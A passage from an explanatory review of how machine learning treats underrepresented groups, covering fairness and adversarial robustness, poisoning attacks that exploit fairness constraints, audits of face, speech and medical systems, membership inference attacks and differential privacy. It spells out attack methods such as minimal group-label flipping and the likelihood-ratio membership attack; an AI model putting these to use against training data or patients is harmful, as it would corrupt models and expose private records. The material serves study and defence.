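| −0.67 (equal errors) | 9.1% / 9.1% | 20.2% / 13.9% | 1.42 / 2.84 | 2.13 |
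| −0.34 (fewest errors) | 4.8% / 12.1% | 12.3% / 17.9% | 1.70 / 2.58 | 2.14 |
| −0.08 (fewest errors under attack) | 2.8% / 14.9% | 7.8% / 21.5% | 1.94 / 2.39 | 2.16 |

Equalising the error rates moves the cut-off towards the tightly packed easy group, while defending against an attacker moves it away. Tran and colleagues proved that both shifts occur in their model if the attacker's limit and the difference in spread between the groups are not too large. They also proved that a stronger fairness penalty moves the cut-off further towards the easy group, until the two error rates are equal.

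Equalising the errors raises the average error under attack from 15.1% to 17.1%, but the whole increase comes from the easy group. The hard group becomes more accurate and also harder to attack. Cresswell describes the opposite effect, in which fairness methods make the groups they help more vulnerable to attack.

The theorem also doesn't cover groups that make up a small share of the training data, because its groups are equally large. Unlike most demographic groups, each one consists of everyone with a particular correct label.

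The experiments used photographs from UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. On UTKFace, the networks predicted either ethnicity or age band, and these labels also defined the groups. As the researchers increased the fairness penalty, accuracy became more equal between groups but fell overall, and the estimated distance from images to the decision boundary shrank. The researchers estimated this distance from the difference between the network's two highest output probabilities, which can also shrink because the network becomes less confident. Attacks on the networks provide more direct evidence of vulnerability. On the ethnicity task, the share of images that the network classified correctly until an attack changed the prediction was up to 9% higher with the penalty than without it.

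The proposed remedy is to cap the loss. Ordinary losses keep growing as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme errors can pull the boundary a long way. The ramp loss,

min(1, max(0, 1 − y × score)), where y is 1 or −1,

never exceeds 1. An example with y = 1 and a score of −5 has a loss of 1, whereas without the cap its loss would be 6. In the experiments, fair models trained with this loss had lower error under attack than those trained with uncapped losses. Tran and colleagues did not test the ramp loss against poisoning. It would limit the influence of a poisoned example far from the boundary, but it would do the same to a rare genuine one.

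### Poisoning a model through its fairness constraint

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, studied models constrained to have equalised odds, meaning equal error rates across groups among people with the same correct label. This constraint can be enforced only on the training data, so an attacker could exploit it by tampering with that data.

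Suppose 40 of 1,000 training records belong to the smallest combination of group and label, and the attacker adds 100 atypical records with that combination. The added records are 9% of the data, and a model trained without the constraint can ignore them. But they make up 71% of the small combination, so a model that gets them all wrong has an error rate of at least 71% there. To satisfy the constraint, it must either learn the atypical records or have an equally high error rate on the other group's records with the same label. Either can worsen its predictions for people outside the training data.

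The researchers tested this on the COMPAS reoffending data, with race as the group. In one version of the attack, the attacker could choose which real records to add but could not change any labels. Most of the records the attack added came from the smallest combination of race and label, Black defendants with the rarer label. The table shows the difference in error rates between the groups on new data, in percentage points, when the added records equalled 10% of the clean data. For the ordinary model, the researchers used an earlier attack designed for models without constraints.

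| Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | 26 |
| Constrained to a difference of 10 points | 11 | 29 |
| Constrained to a difference of 1 point | 6 | 37 |
| Constrained to no difference | 7 | 53 |

Under attack, models with stricter constraints were less fair. The constrained models also lost more accuracy than ordinary ones. When the added records equalled 20% of the clean data, the constrained models were little better than always predicting the most common label. When the added records equalled 10%, the model with the one-point constraint classified about 20% of them correctly, while the ordinary model got nearly all of them wrong because it had learned almost nothing from the poison.

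White defendants, who made up 61% of the training data, lost more accuracy than Black defendants under the constrained models but less under the ordinary one. The attacker therefore exploited the smaller group, but much of the harm fell on the larger one. The experiment may overstate the danger, because Chang and colleagues first removed hard-to-predict records from the clean training and test data and gave them to the attacker. A model trained on ordinary data would already have seen such records.

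### The least corruption needed

An attacker can also change which group people appear to belong to. Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, calculated how little data an attacker has to alter to defeat a fairness constraint. They considered equal opportunity, which requires the model to approve the same proportion of deserving people in each group. The attacker wants the learner to choose the model that it would have chosen without the constraint. To do so, the attacker makes that model look fair. The smallest share of the data that the attacker must change is

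gap × (share of the data that comes from deserving members of the smaller group) / max(approval rate, rejection rate).

Both rates cover all deserving people, and the gap is the largest difference between any one group's approval rate and the overall rate. A "smaller" group is one with fewer deserving members.

For example, among 1,000 loan applicants, the unconstrained model approves 320 of 400 deserving people in a large group and 25 of 50 in a small one. The approval rates are 80%, 50% and 76.7% overall, so the formula gives

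0.267 × 0.05 / 0.767 = 1.7%, or about 17 records.

The attacker relabels 17 of the small group's rejected applicants as members of the large group. The recorded approval rate is then 25 out of 33 (about 76%) for the small group and 320 out of 417 (about 77%) for the large group. No one's application or correct answer has changed, so the unconstrained model still has the lowest error, and it now appears to satisfy the constraint.

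If the groups instead have 250 and 200 deserving members, with the same approval rates of 80% and 50%, the attacker must change 50 records. Attacking the smaller group takes fewer changed records, as in several of the poisoning experiments described earlier, but they amount to a larger proportion of the group's deserving members (about 35%, compared with 25%).

The formula is exact if only one model has the lowest error without the constraint and the learner can find the best fair model for the whole population. In experiments on artificial data, Jo and colleagues made three fair learning methods significantly unfair by changing 3.2% of the records. Two of these methods were designed to withstand corrupted data.

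### A test on five datasets

*Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ruiz Guinazu, master's thesis, Louvain, 2025–2026) tests this attack on data about income, bank marketing, reoffending, credit and law students. It compares ordinary logistic regression with two versions that limit the link between predictions and group membership. One version applies the limit to the predicted probabilities, and the other applies it to each person's distance from the decision boundary.

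The results support the claim that strict constraints make a model more vulnerable to attack. With the strictest setting of the probability-based version, the attack raised the average difference between groups in favourable predictions from 6.3 to 18.7 percentage points. With the loosest setting, it added only 4.4 points. Accuracy tended to rise slightly under attack, because the constrained model moved back towards the unconstrained one. The attack could not change the ordinary model's results, because it alters only group membership and ordinary training has no constraint that uses it.

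A second attack, which adds poisoned records, had no statistically significant effect on the ordinary model. When these records equalled 15% of the training set, the difference between groups rose from about 7 to 21.5 points in the boundary-based model, with no loss of accuracy. In the probability-based model, the difference stayed near 6 points, but accuracy fell. The effect of an attack therefore depends on the form of the constraint as well as its strictness, although neither version was consistently more robust against the attack on group membership.

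Ruiz Guinazu concludes that the vulnerability comes from enforcing fairness and is not inherent in logistic regression. This conclusion is too broad, because Rose, Suya and Evans successfully poisoned unconstrained linear models. The thesis also did not repeat Chang's attack or vary group sizes, so it is only a partial replication.

### Telling rare examples from poisoned ones

Verified group labels would remove the need to guess which examples come from a small group, but whoever verifies them must also check the class labels. In the Waterbirds backdoor attack, a landbird on land with the false label "waterbird" counts as a waterbird on land, so group DRO would place it in the smallest group and could amplify its effect. A person looking at the photograph would notice the error. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not test this remedy.

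The attack by Jo and colleagues changes only group membership, so verifying membership should stop it. Verification would not stop the version of Chang and colleagues' attack that uses only real records, because the labels and group memberships in those records are all correct. To stop that version, the defender would have to control how people select records for the training data.

Trusted data have been tested directly only once, when Jo and colleagues attacked three methods. One of them, FR-Train, had a clean validation set, but the attack still made it unfair. The test covered only this one use of trusted examples, on artificial data, so others may work better. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest giving defences a clean reference set with equal numbers from each group, but they did not try it. Existing defences of this kind use 10 to 1,000 clean examples, usually with the same mix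 of groups as the training data. At the proportions in Waterbirds, even 1,000 examples would include only about 12 waterbirds on land.

Collecting more genuine examples from the group should make its members look less like outliers. The closest available evidence comes from running EPIc on different amounts of CelebA. With a tenth of the data, worst-group accuracy was 14.3 points lower when EPIc did not protect small groups (40.5% versus 54.8%). With all of the data, it was 2.3 points lower (43.6% versus 45.9%). But the gap shrank mostly because accuracy fell in the version that protected small groups, and the amount of poison also grew with the data. None of these studies tested the idea directly by holding the poison fixed while adding genuine examples from the small group.

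## Audits of released face, speech and medical systems

Audits measure how accurate finished systems are for different groups when the systems are not under attack. They have found large gaps in face recognition, speech recognition and medical imaging. They are less useful for explaining these gaps, because auditors can rarely see a system's training data and because lighting, image quality and age can also cause errors.

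### Face recognition since Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind is Gender Shades (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The classifiers' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that people with lighter skin made up about 80% of one standard face dataset and 86% of another. Many people concluded that unbalanced training data had caused the errors, although the companies had not disclosed what data they used.

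Most later audits concern face recognition, which compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. A false match occurs when the system treats two different people as one, and a false non-match occurs when it treats two photographs of one person as showing different people. In a 2019 study of algorithms submitted by developers for testing, NIST found that most performed differently across demographic groups. Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that the ranking of algorithms had changed but the demographic gaps remained.

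Patrick Grother of NIST showed results for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics in a June presentation, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026). NIST compared portraits of different people who shared a sex, an age group and a country of birth, using the same acceptance threshold for everyone.

| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
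| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. Grother chose these groups to show how far apart the rates can be, so most differences are smaller.

False matches multiply when a shop or a police force searches a database for a face. If the database holds N people and the false match rate is small, the chance that a search wrongly returns someone is roughly

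N × false match rate.

In another of Grother's examples, a database contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the first group, 1 in 10 million within the second, and zero between them. A search for someone from the first group who is not in the database has a 20% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for someone from the second. If the operator searches for 1,000 such people from each group, the system produces about 200 false matches for the first group and 8 for the second, so the first group accounts for 96% of the false matches despite making up a fifth of the database.

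NIST's 2019 report, whose summary Explore AI Ethics (2019) reposted, found that a few developers had supplied highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Such a difference is therefore avoidable, at least for the groups and photographs that NIST tested. On a related task, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that demographic gaps were shrinking among newly submitted age-estimation algorithms.

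As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* also describes how staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers and sometimes banned them from stores because of false matches. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years and noted higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

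### Photographs or training data

The two kinds of error tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on the photograph. They become more common when a camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, or when nobody adjusts it for very tall or very short people and it photographs their faces at an angle. Training on more people from a group might make an algorithm more tolerant of bad photographs, but better photography would address the cause directly.

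False matches occur even in excellent photographs, mainly because the faces are similar. NIST names underrepresentation in the training data as one possible reason an algorithm gives one group higher similarity scores than another. Its false match rates come from high-quality frontal portraits, so bad lighting is unlikely to explain the differences in the table. Image quality may still matter in shops and on the street, since Grother showed that very low resolution or a face turned to the side can also raise the false match rate.

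The best hint that training data matters comes from comparing developers. NIST's 2019 study found generally higher false match rates for East Asian faces, but Grother pointed out that some Chinese algorithms have low rates on Chinese faces. This difference suggests that the faces themselves aren't the whole problem. Chinese developers probably train on more Chinese faces, but nobody outside these companies can check, because NIST tests algorithms without seeing their training data. The experiment described earlier, which varied the racial mix of 5,000 training images, is better evidence that a group's share of the training data affects accuracy.

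Age can also cause errors because faces change over time. Grother presented a test in which an algorithm searched a database of 1.6 million people, balanced by NIST for sex and age group, for faces photographed 10 to 15 years after the originals. The algorithm more often missed people who had been teenagers in the first photograph, which Grother attributed to how fast young faces change. Training on more teenagers might help, but their two photographs would still differ more than an adult's.

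### Face detection in corrupted photographs

A system must detect a face before it can recognise it. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested how well six systems detect faces in degraded photographs. Three were commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three were the academic models MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face.

The researchers took 66,662 photographs from four datasets, with at most 1,500 from any one combination of traits. They made 75 corrupted versions of each by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow, random noise and changes in brightness, at five levels of severity. With the originals, this gave more than five million images for each system to process.

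The datasets did not record where the faces were, so the researchers compared a system's output on each corrupted photograph with the same system's output on the original. The score depends on how well the two sets of face outlines overlap. This isolates the effect of the corruption but does not measure accuracy, because a system that outlines the same wrong part of a photograph both times is not penalized.

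| Trait | Group more affected by corruption | Where the difference appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Oldest people, compared with middle-aged people | All 24 combinations of system and dataset |
| Gender presentation | Masculine-presenting people | 19 of 24 combinations (4 went the other way, 1 showed no difference) |
| Skin type | Darker-skinned people | All six systems, on the one dataset that recorded skin type |
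| Lighting | Dimly lit people | Five of six systems, on the same dataset |

Underrepresentation is a plausible explanation for the results on age and skin type, but a poor one for those on gender, because men are seldom scarce in collections of face photographs. Dooley and colleagues suggested that women's hairstyles may make the head take up more of the image, but they had no data to test this. The differences also varied with the kind of photograph. The gender difference was smallest on UTKFace, where each image has one main subject, and the age difference was largest on a dataset of whole scenes, some with several people.

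The systems did worse on darker-skinned people in bright light, but the difference between skin types fell to zero in dim light. It therefore cannot be explained only by more darker-skinned people appearing in dim videos. Dim light may remove the difference by leaving too little contrast in everyone's face. Contrast could also explain the difference in bright light, since photographers and camera makers long favoured lighter skin, and Dooley and colleagues mention brightness as a possible cause. Researchers could test this by changing the brightness and contrast of the same faces and running the systems again.

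The commercial systems were not consistently fairer than the academic ones, which nobody had designed with fairness in mind. The researchers had no access to the commercial systems' training data, so they could not compare any group's errors with its share of that data.

### Why noise is a poor guide to attacks

Dooley and colleagues did not test adversarial changes, so their results do not show which groups are easier to attack. An adversarial change differs from random noise because the attacker chooses the direction in which the pixel values change.

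Suppose an image consists of d numbers, and noise with a standard deviation of σ changes each one independently. The total size of the change is about σ√d, but it moves the image only about σ towards any particular boundary, because nearly all of the change is in other directions. An attacker who makes a change of the same total size can move the image the full σ√d towards the boundary, which is 100 times as far for an image of 10,000 numbers.

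The group whose faces are most robust to random changes may not be the most robust to attack, because the decision boundaries of deep networks curve. If the boundary were flat, both kinds of robustness would depend on the distance to it, and groups would rank the same on each. Suppose that for faces in group A the boundary is 2 units away in a few directions and more than 20 in all the others, while for faces in group B it is 5 units away in every direction. Random changes of size 6 would cause errors on every face in group B and almost none in group A, but an attacker limited to changes of size 3 could cause errors on every face in group A and none in group B. Robustness bias, the difference in boundary distance between groups, therefore needs to be measured separately from errors under random changes.

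### Speech recognition by dialect and accent

Audits of speech recognition use the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

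The difference in error rates between Black and white speakers was just as large when they said identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar cannot account for it. Koenecke and colleagues traced it to the part of each system that interprets sounds, and recommended training on more African American speech. The companies have updated their systems many times since then, so the figures are out of date.

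In a later audit, Graham and Roll (2024) found a similar pattern by accent in Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. Whisper was more accurate on American accents than on British or Australian ones, and on native English speakers than on non-native speakers. OpenAI had published the hours of training audio for each language but not for each accent, so even for a system as open as Whisper, an auditor cannot plot errors against each group's share of the training data.

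### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Medical audits pay particular attention to underdiagnosis, where a model classifies a sick patient as healthy. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured it in research classifiers that they had trained on large public collections of chest X-rays. These models were not in use at hospitals. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) summarises the result as more frequent underdiagnosis among female, young, Black and low-income patients. This pattern arose without any tampering with the data, though the poisoning experiments showed that an attacker can also produce it by changing labels.

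Women supply more than 40% of the X-rays in those collections, so a small training share cannot fully explain the gap. Part of it may come from using one cut-off for groups whose risks differ. Suppose that in every group, X-rays with strong signs of disease carry a 60% risk and those with faint signs carry a 10% risk. A model estimates both risks perfectly and flags everyone above 30%.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
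|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 50% of patients | 10% of patients |
| Faint signs | 50% of patients | 90% of patients |
| Sick patients, as a share of the group | 35% | 15% |
| Sick patients whom the model misses | 14% | 60% |

The model misses most of the sick younger patients, even though it has learned all there is to learn from these signs. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of these patients but also flag more healthy people.

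Another approach is to remove demographic information from the data a diagnostic model uses. Askari and Golnari took the lists of numbers that existing image models produce from X-rays and altered them so that no linear classifier could recover a patient's sex, race or age. They then trained new diagnostic classifiers on the altered numbers. This reduced the differences in underdiagnosis between age groups. They calculated the alteration using all the patients, including those in the test set. The experiment therefore shows the potential of the approach, but a hospital could not apply the method directly.

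A correction that works on one hospital's patients may not work on another's. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that removing demographic shortcuts closed fairness gaps on data like the training data. However, the models with the smallest gaps on that data were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings.

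The example above suggests one reason. Suppose doctors at a second hospital send younger patients for X-rays only when they have serious symptoms, so that half of them show strong signs of disease. With the common cut-off, the model would miss 14% of the sick patients in each age group. If engineers had lowered the cut-off for younger patients to suit the first hospital, it would cause unnecessary false alarms at the second, where there is no gap to correct. A hospital therefore has to measure the gaps again on its own patients.

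### Rare anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models could recognise rare anatomical features that have little to do with demographics. These are features such as six fingers on a hand, a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined (about 1 in 500 people), and organs arranged as a mirror image of the usual layout (about 1 in 10,000).

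One audit tested 25 models on 100 medical images of atypical anatomy and 100 matched images of typical anatomy. The images ranged from X-rays and ultrasound to ordinary photographs. The models and three medical students answered the same simple questions, such as how many kidneys an image showed.

| Who answered | Accuracy, typical anatomy | Accuracy, atypical anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
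| All 25 models, average | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% |

The students' accuracy also fell on the atypical images, but by only 8 points, compared with 43 for the average model. Image quality does not explain the difference, because it was similar in the two sets and the gap remained when the researchers degraded the images.

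The wrong answers suggest that the models relied on what bodies usually look like. When an image showed extra fingers, they answered "five" 74% of the time. When the kidneys were joined into one, they answered "two" 96% of the time. This also casts doubt on the high scores for typical anatomy, because a model that gave the textbook answer regardless of the image would get nearly all questions about typical anatomy right and nearly all questions about atypical anatomy wrong. Of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came closest to that pattern.

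Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies. In one family of models, the smallest was right about atypical anatomy 25.0% of the time, and the largest, with more than 100 times as many parameters, was right 25.9% of the time. Letting models reason for longer changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Warning them that the anatomy might be unusual usually raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points, but lowered it for one model. When allowed to answer "unsure", leading models did so for only 2.5% of the atypical images, so a doctor would have had little warning of the errors. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

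The failures fit the theory about rare answers better than the theory about small groups. In this test, an unusual body always comes with an unusual correct answer, so a model that tends to give common answers will fail on it. Nothing in these results suggests that a model would be worse at finding pneumonia in a person with a horseshoe kidney. The researchers did not know how many horseshoe kidneys or six-fingered hands were in each model's training data, so they could not test whether accuracy rises with the number of examples.

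## Audits of which patients a medical model exposes

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record uses a trained model's outputs to work out whether that record was in the training data. The attack relies on memorisation, which in Feldman's theory matters most for rare cases, and doesn't alter any inputs or training data. Measuring how well these attacks work therefore tests the proposed mechanism more directly than comparing error rates does.

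Membership in a training set can be sensitive in itself. Ben Glocker of Imperial College London, quoted by Ntumba, gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether an immunotherapy will work against cancer. A patient's blood test alone may not reveal cancer, but its presence in that model's training data could. Membership would reveal much less if the model had learned from the general population. According to the Technical University of Munich's statement *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, the person's record, and computers running models based on the same type of data.

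### Comparing models trained with and without a record

Models tend to be more confident about records they have seen, but some records are easy for any model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore compared each record with itself. Their likelihood-ratio attack works as follows:

1. Train many models on random samples of similar data, with the record in half of the samples.
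2. Note each model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that did not.
4. Query the target model, and calculate how much likelier its answer is under the first curve than under the second.

Suppose that models typically give an unusual X-ray's correct label 90% confidence if they trained on it and 60% if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds in both cases. If the target model gives 85%, that answer is about 22 times as likely if the model trained on the X-ray as if it did not.

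The same curves give a vulnerability score for each record. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve, the score is

Φ((μ_with − μ_without) / √(σ²_with + σ²_without)),

where Φ is again the fraction of a standard bell curve below a given value. The score is the chance that a model trained with the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. The unusual X-ray scores 0.99. An ordinary one, on which confidence rises only from 97.0% to 97.2%, scores 0.54.

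An average over all records can hide the vulnerable ones. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. Its overall accuracy is 50.05%, the same as that of a useless attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person.

### Results for individual patients

*Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, June 2026) is one of the first audits of medical models to report privacy risk for each patient. It covers seven datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and health records. One contained 21,799 ECGs and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

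The attack was almost always right for some patients, even when its average success was close to chance. Larger models exposed more people. DHInsights' *In AI training data, underrepresented populations face greater privacy risks* (2026) reports near-perfect attack success for between 1 in 10,000 patients and, in the largest models, 1 in 10.

Knolle and colleagues found that attacks succeeded disproportionately often against underrepresented groups, whether the groups were defined by disease, race, insurance, sex or how a hospital took the images. Nature Asia's *Health sciences* (2026) reports that the less common sex was at higher risk. In one emergency department dataset, according to DHInsights, records from Black patients were 31% more common among the highest-risk records than in the dataset as a whole. Records from patients with cancer were 18% more common, and those from patients on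 Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) were 126% more common.

These are relative figures for a small set of records, and most records from these groups were not among the most exposed. Knolle told Physics World that minority patients were over-represented in the top 1% of risk. If the emergency department figures use the same cut-off, a record from a Medicaid patient had about a 2.3% chance of being in the top 1%, and a record from a Black patient about 1.3%, compared with 1% for all records.

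### How far the audit tests the mechanism

The vulnerability score depends on how much a model's confidence on a record changes when its training data include that record, which is close to Feldman and Zhang's measure of memorisation. Because the comparison uses the same record each time, a blurred image or a difficult diagnosis cannot by itself produce a high score. The audits of face and speech recognition did not control for difficulty in this way.

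Comparisons between groups are less certain. Askari and Golnari note that group size explained only part of the over-representation that Knolle and colleagues found. That part fits the theory, since a small group is likely to have more cases with nothing similar in the data, but the rest needs another explanation. Models also memorise wrongly labelled records, because they can't reproduce a wrong label without having seen it, so a group with less reliable diagnoses would look more exposed whatever its size. Patients who visit hospital often may also contribute several similar records, which could reinforce one another in training.

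The scores may be too high. Researchers usually draw all the training samples from one fixed pool, so the samples overlap and the models vary less than they would with fresh data. This makes the two bell curves look narrower and easier to tell apart. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, propose correcting for this by multiplying the number inside Φ by √(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the pool in each sample. With half the pool in each sample, the unusual X-ray's score falls from 0.99 to 0.96, and a score of 0.90 falls to 0.82. On census data, the method tended to overcorrect. Because it shrinks every score by the same rule, it changes how many patients count as highly exposed but not their ranking, so it would not remove the differences between groups.

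### Demographic traits in chest X-rays

Image models detect age, sex and race from X-rays, which might make patients from recognisable groups easier to identify. Askari and Golnari tested this in November 2026 with the image models and altered features they had used to study underdiagnosis. They sampled 15,000 patients from each of two public collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14. For each combination of image model and type of diagnostic classifier, they trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the audited patients.

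The audit measured how strongly the features revealed each patient's group, using the probability that a linear classifier assigned to the correct group, adjusted for how common the group was. On CheXpert, this measure had practically no link with the patient's vulnerability. All 72 tests, covering different traits, models and repeated runs, met a strict standard for "no meaningful association". On the other dataset, six tests for age did not meet that standard, but in all six, patients whose age was easier to predict from the features were slightly less exposed.

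Removing the demographic information that a linear classifier could extract also had little effect on the attack. For the most exposed combination of features and classifier, the attack's average score was 0.907 before the removal and 0.913 after. This is weaker evidence than the correlations because a more flexible classifier could still recover sex almost perfectly.

These results don't show that small groups are safe. The tests controlled for group size, the number of X-rays per patient, and how unusual the patient's features were, so they measured whether a readable trait adds to the risk, not whether belonging to a rare group does.

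The classifier's design mattered far more. The table shows results from one run on CheXpert with features from RAD-DINO, an image model for radiology.

| Diagnostic classifier | Diagnostic performance (AUROC) | Average attack score | Patients scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| Network with 64 units, 30 passes through the data | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
| Network with 512 units, 5 passes | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
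| Network with 512 units, 30 passes | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

Training the largest network for 30 passes instead of five exposed about 20 times as many patients and did not improve diagnosis. Feldman's theory concerns memorisation that improves accuracy, but most of the memorisation here did not, and engineers could have avoided it without making diagnosis worse. RAD-DINO was itself trained on CheXpert images, so other image models may leak less. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also links leakage to overfitting, and finds that the attack's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new examples to its loss on training examples.

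Patients with many findings, rare findings or X-rays unlike anyone else's tended to be more exposed. The number of X-rays per patient seemed to matter even more, but mainly because Askari and Golnari scored each patient by their most vulnerable X-ray. If 1% of X-rays score above 0.9 at random, a patient with one X-ray has a 1% chance of a high score and a patient with 20 has an 18% chance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers instead used a patient's average score or a randomly chosen X-ray. All the factors together then explained only 7% to 30% of the variation between patients.

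### Differential privacy

The main proposed remedy is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the trained model. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, it requires that

Pr(first dataset gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(second dataset gives a model in S) + δ,

where a smaller ε means stronger protection and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. At each training step, the usual method works out how each example would adjust the model, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size (called clipping), and adds random noise to the total. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders can identify at most about 0.27% of the people in the training data. With ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may still fail. The limit is the same for every record, so rare patients,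 who are the most exposed without it, have the most to gain.

Underrepresented patients may lose the most accuracy under differential privacy, because it suppresses the memorisation that rare cases can depend on. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained networks to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s, which remained common. With differential privacy (ε of about 6), accuracy was 77% on the 8s and 98% on the 2s.

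Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%. Together they did much more harm, because a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The network was still getting these wrong, so they produced large adjustments. Late in training, the average adjustment was about 110 for the 8s and 11 for common digits, and clipping cut both to about 1. The 8s' remaining influence was then similar in size to the noise.

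As in the experiments on adversarial training, a rare digit is a class the model predicts, not an underrepresented group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested an underrepresented group by training a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Differential privacy again reduced accuracy more for the underrepresented group, but the darker-skinned faces came from a different dataset, so differences between the photographs may have contributed.

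Differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups, but it does not always do so. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes an experiment in which accuracy fell by 7 points on common classes and 68 points on a rare one. But in tests on census data, differential privacy sometimes reduced accuracy more for men than for women, even though the model trained without it was less accurate for women. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which the unequal loss of accuracy depends on each group's share of the data, how strong its features are, and how severely clipping affects it.

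Sampling small groups more often during private training can narrow the gap. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports that this worked on several datasets but lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points on CelebA. According to the review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), most medical studies report fairness at only one privacy level, so it is hard to say what a hospital should expect.

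The protection also has to cover patients, not just single records. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, September 2026) found that memorised records can affect a patient's later care even without an attacker. In simulations, models that had trained on a patient's old records were more likely to miss a new condition when the patient returned. Limiting each record's influence reduced this effect but did not remove it, even at ε = 1, because one patient's records resemble each other. Limiting each patient's influence almost eliminated it.

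Both versions lowered diagnostic performance, which contradicts TUM's statement that differential privacy does not affect a model's calculations. Part of the loss in the patient-level version came from keeping only one record per patient, which better methods might avoid. The researchers did not break down their results by group, so nobody yet knows whether underrepresented patients are also more likely to receive these wrong diagnoses, or how much accuracy they would lose under patient-level protection.

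## Evaluations of language models in languages with little training data

Language models, the software behind chatbots, learn mostly from text that developers collect from the web. Researchers call a language low-resource if little text is available for training. Speakers of these languages are the clearest example of an underrepresented group for language models, because a language's share of the web is fairly easy to estimate and is often far below its speakers' share of the world's population.

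*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) sorts 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten languages, including English and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. Six each make up less than 0.1%, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, which each have tens of millions of speakers. Developers seldom publish the exact mix of languages they train on, so a language's share of Common Crawl is only a rough guide to its share of the training data.

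### Accuracy and everyday advice

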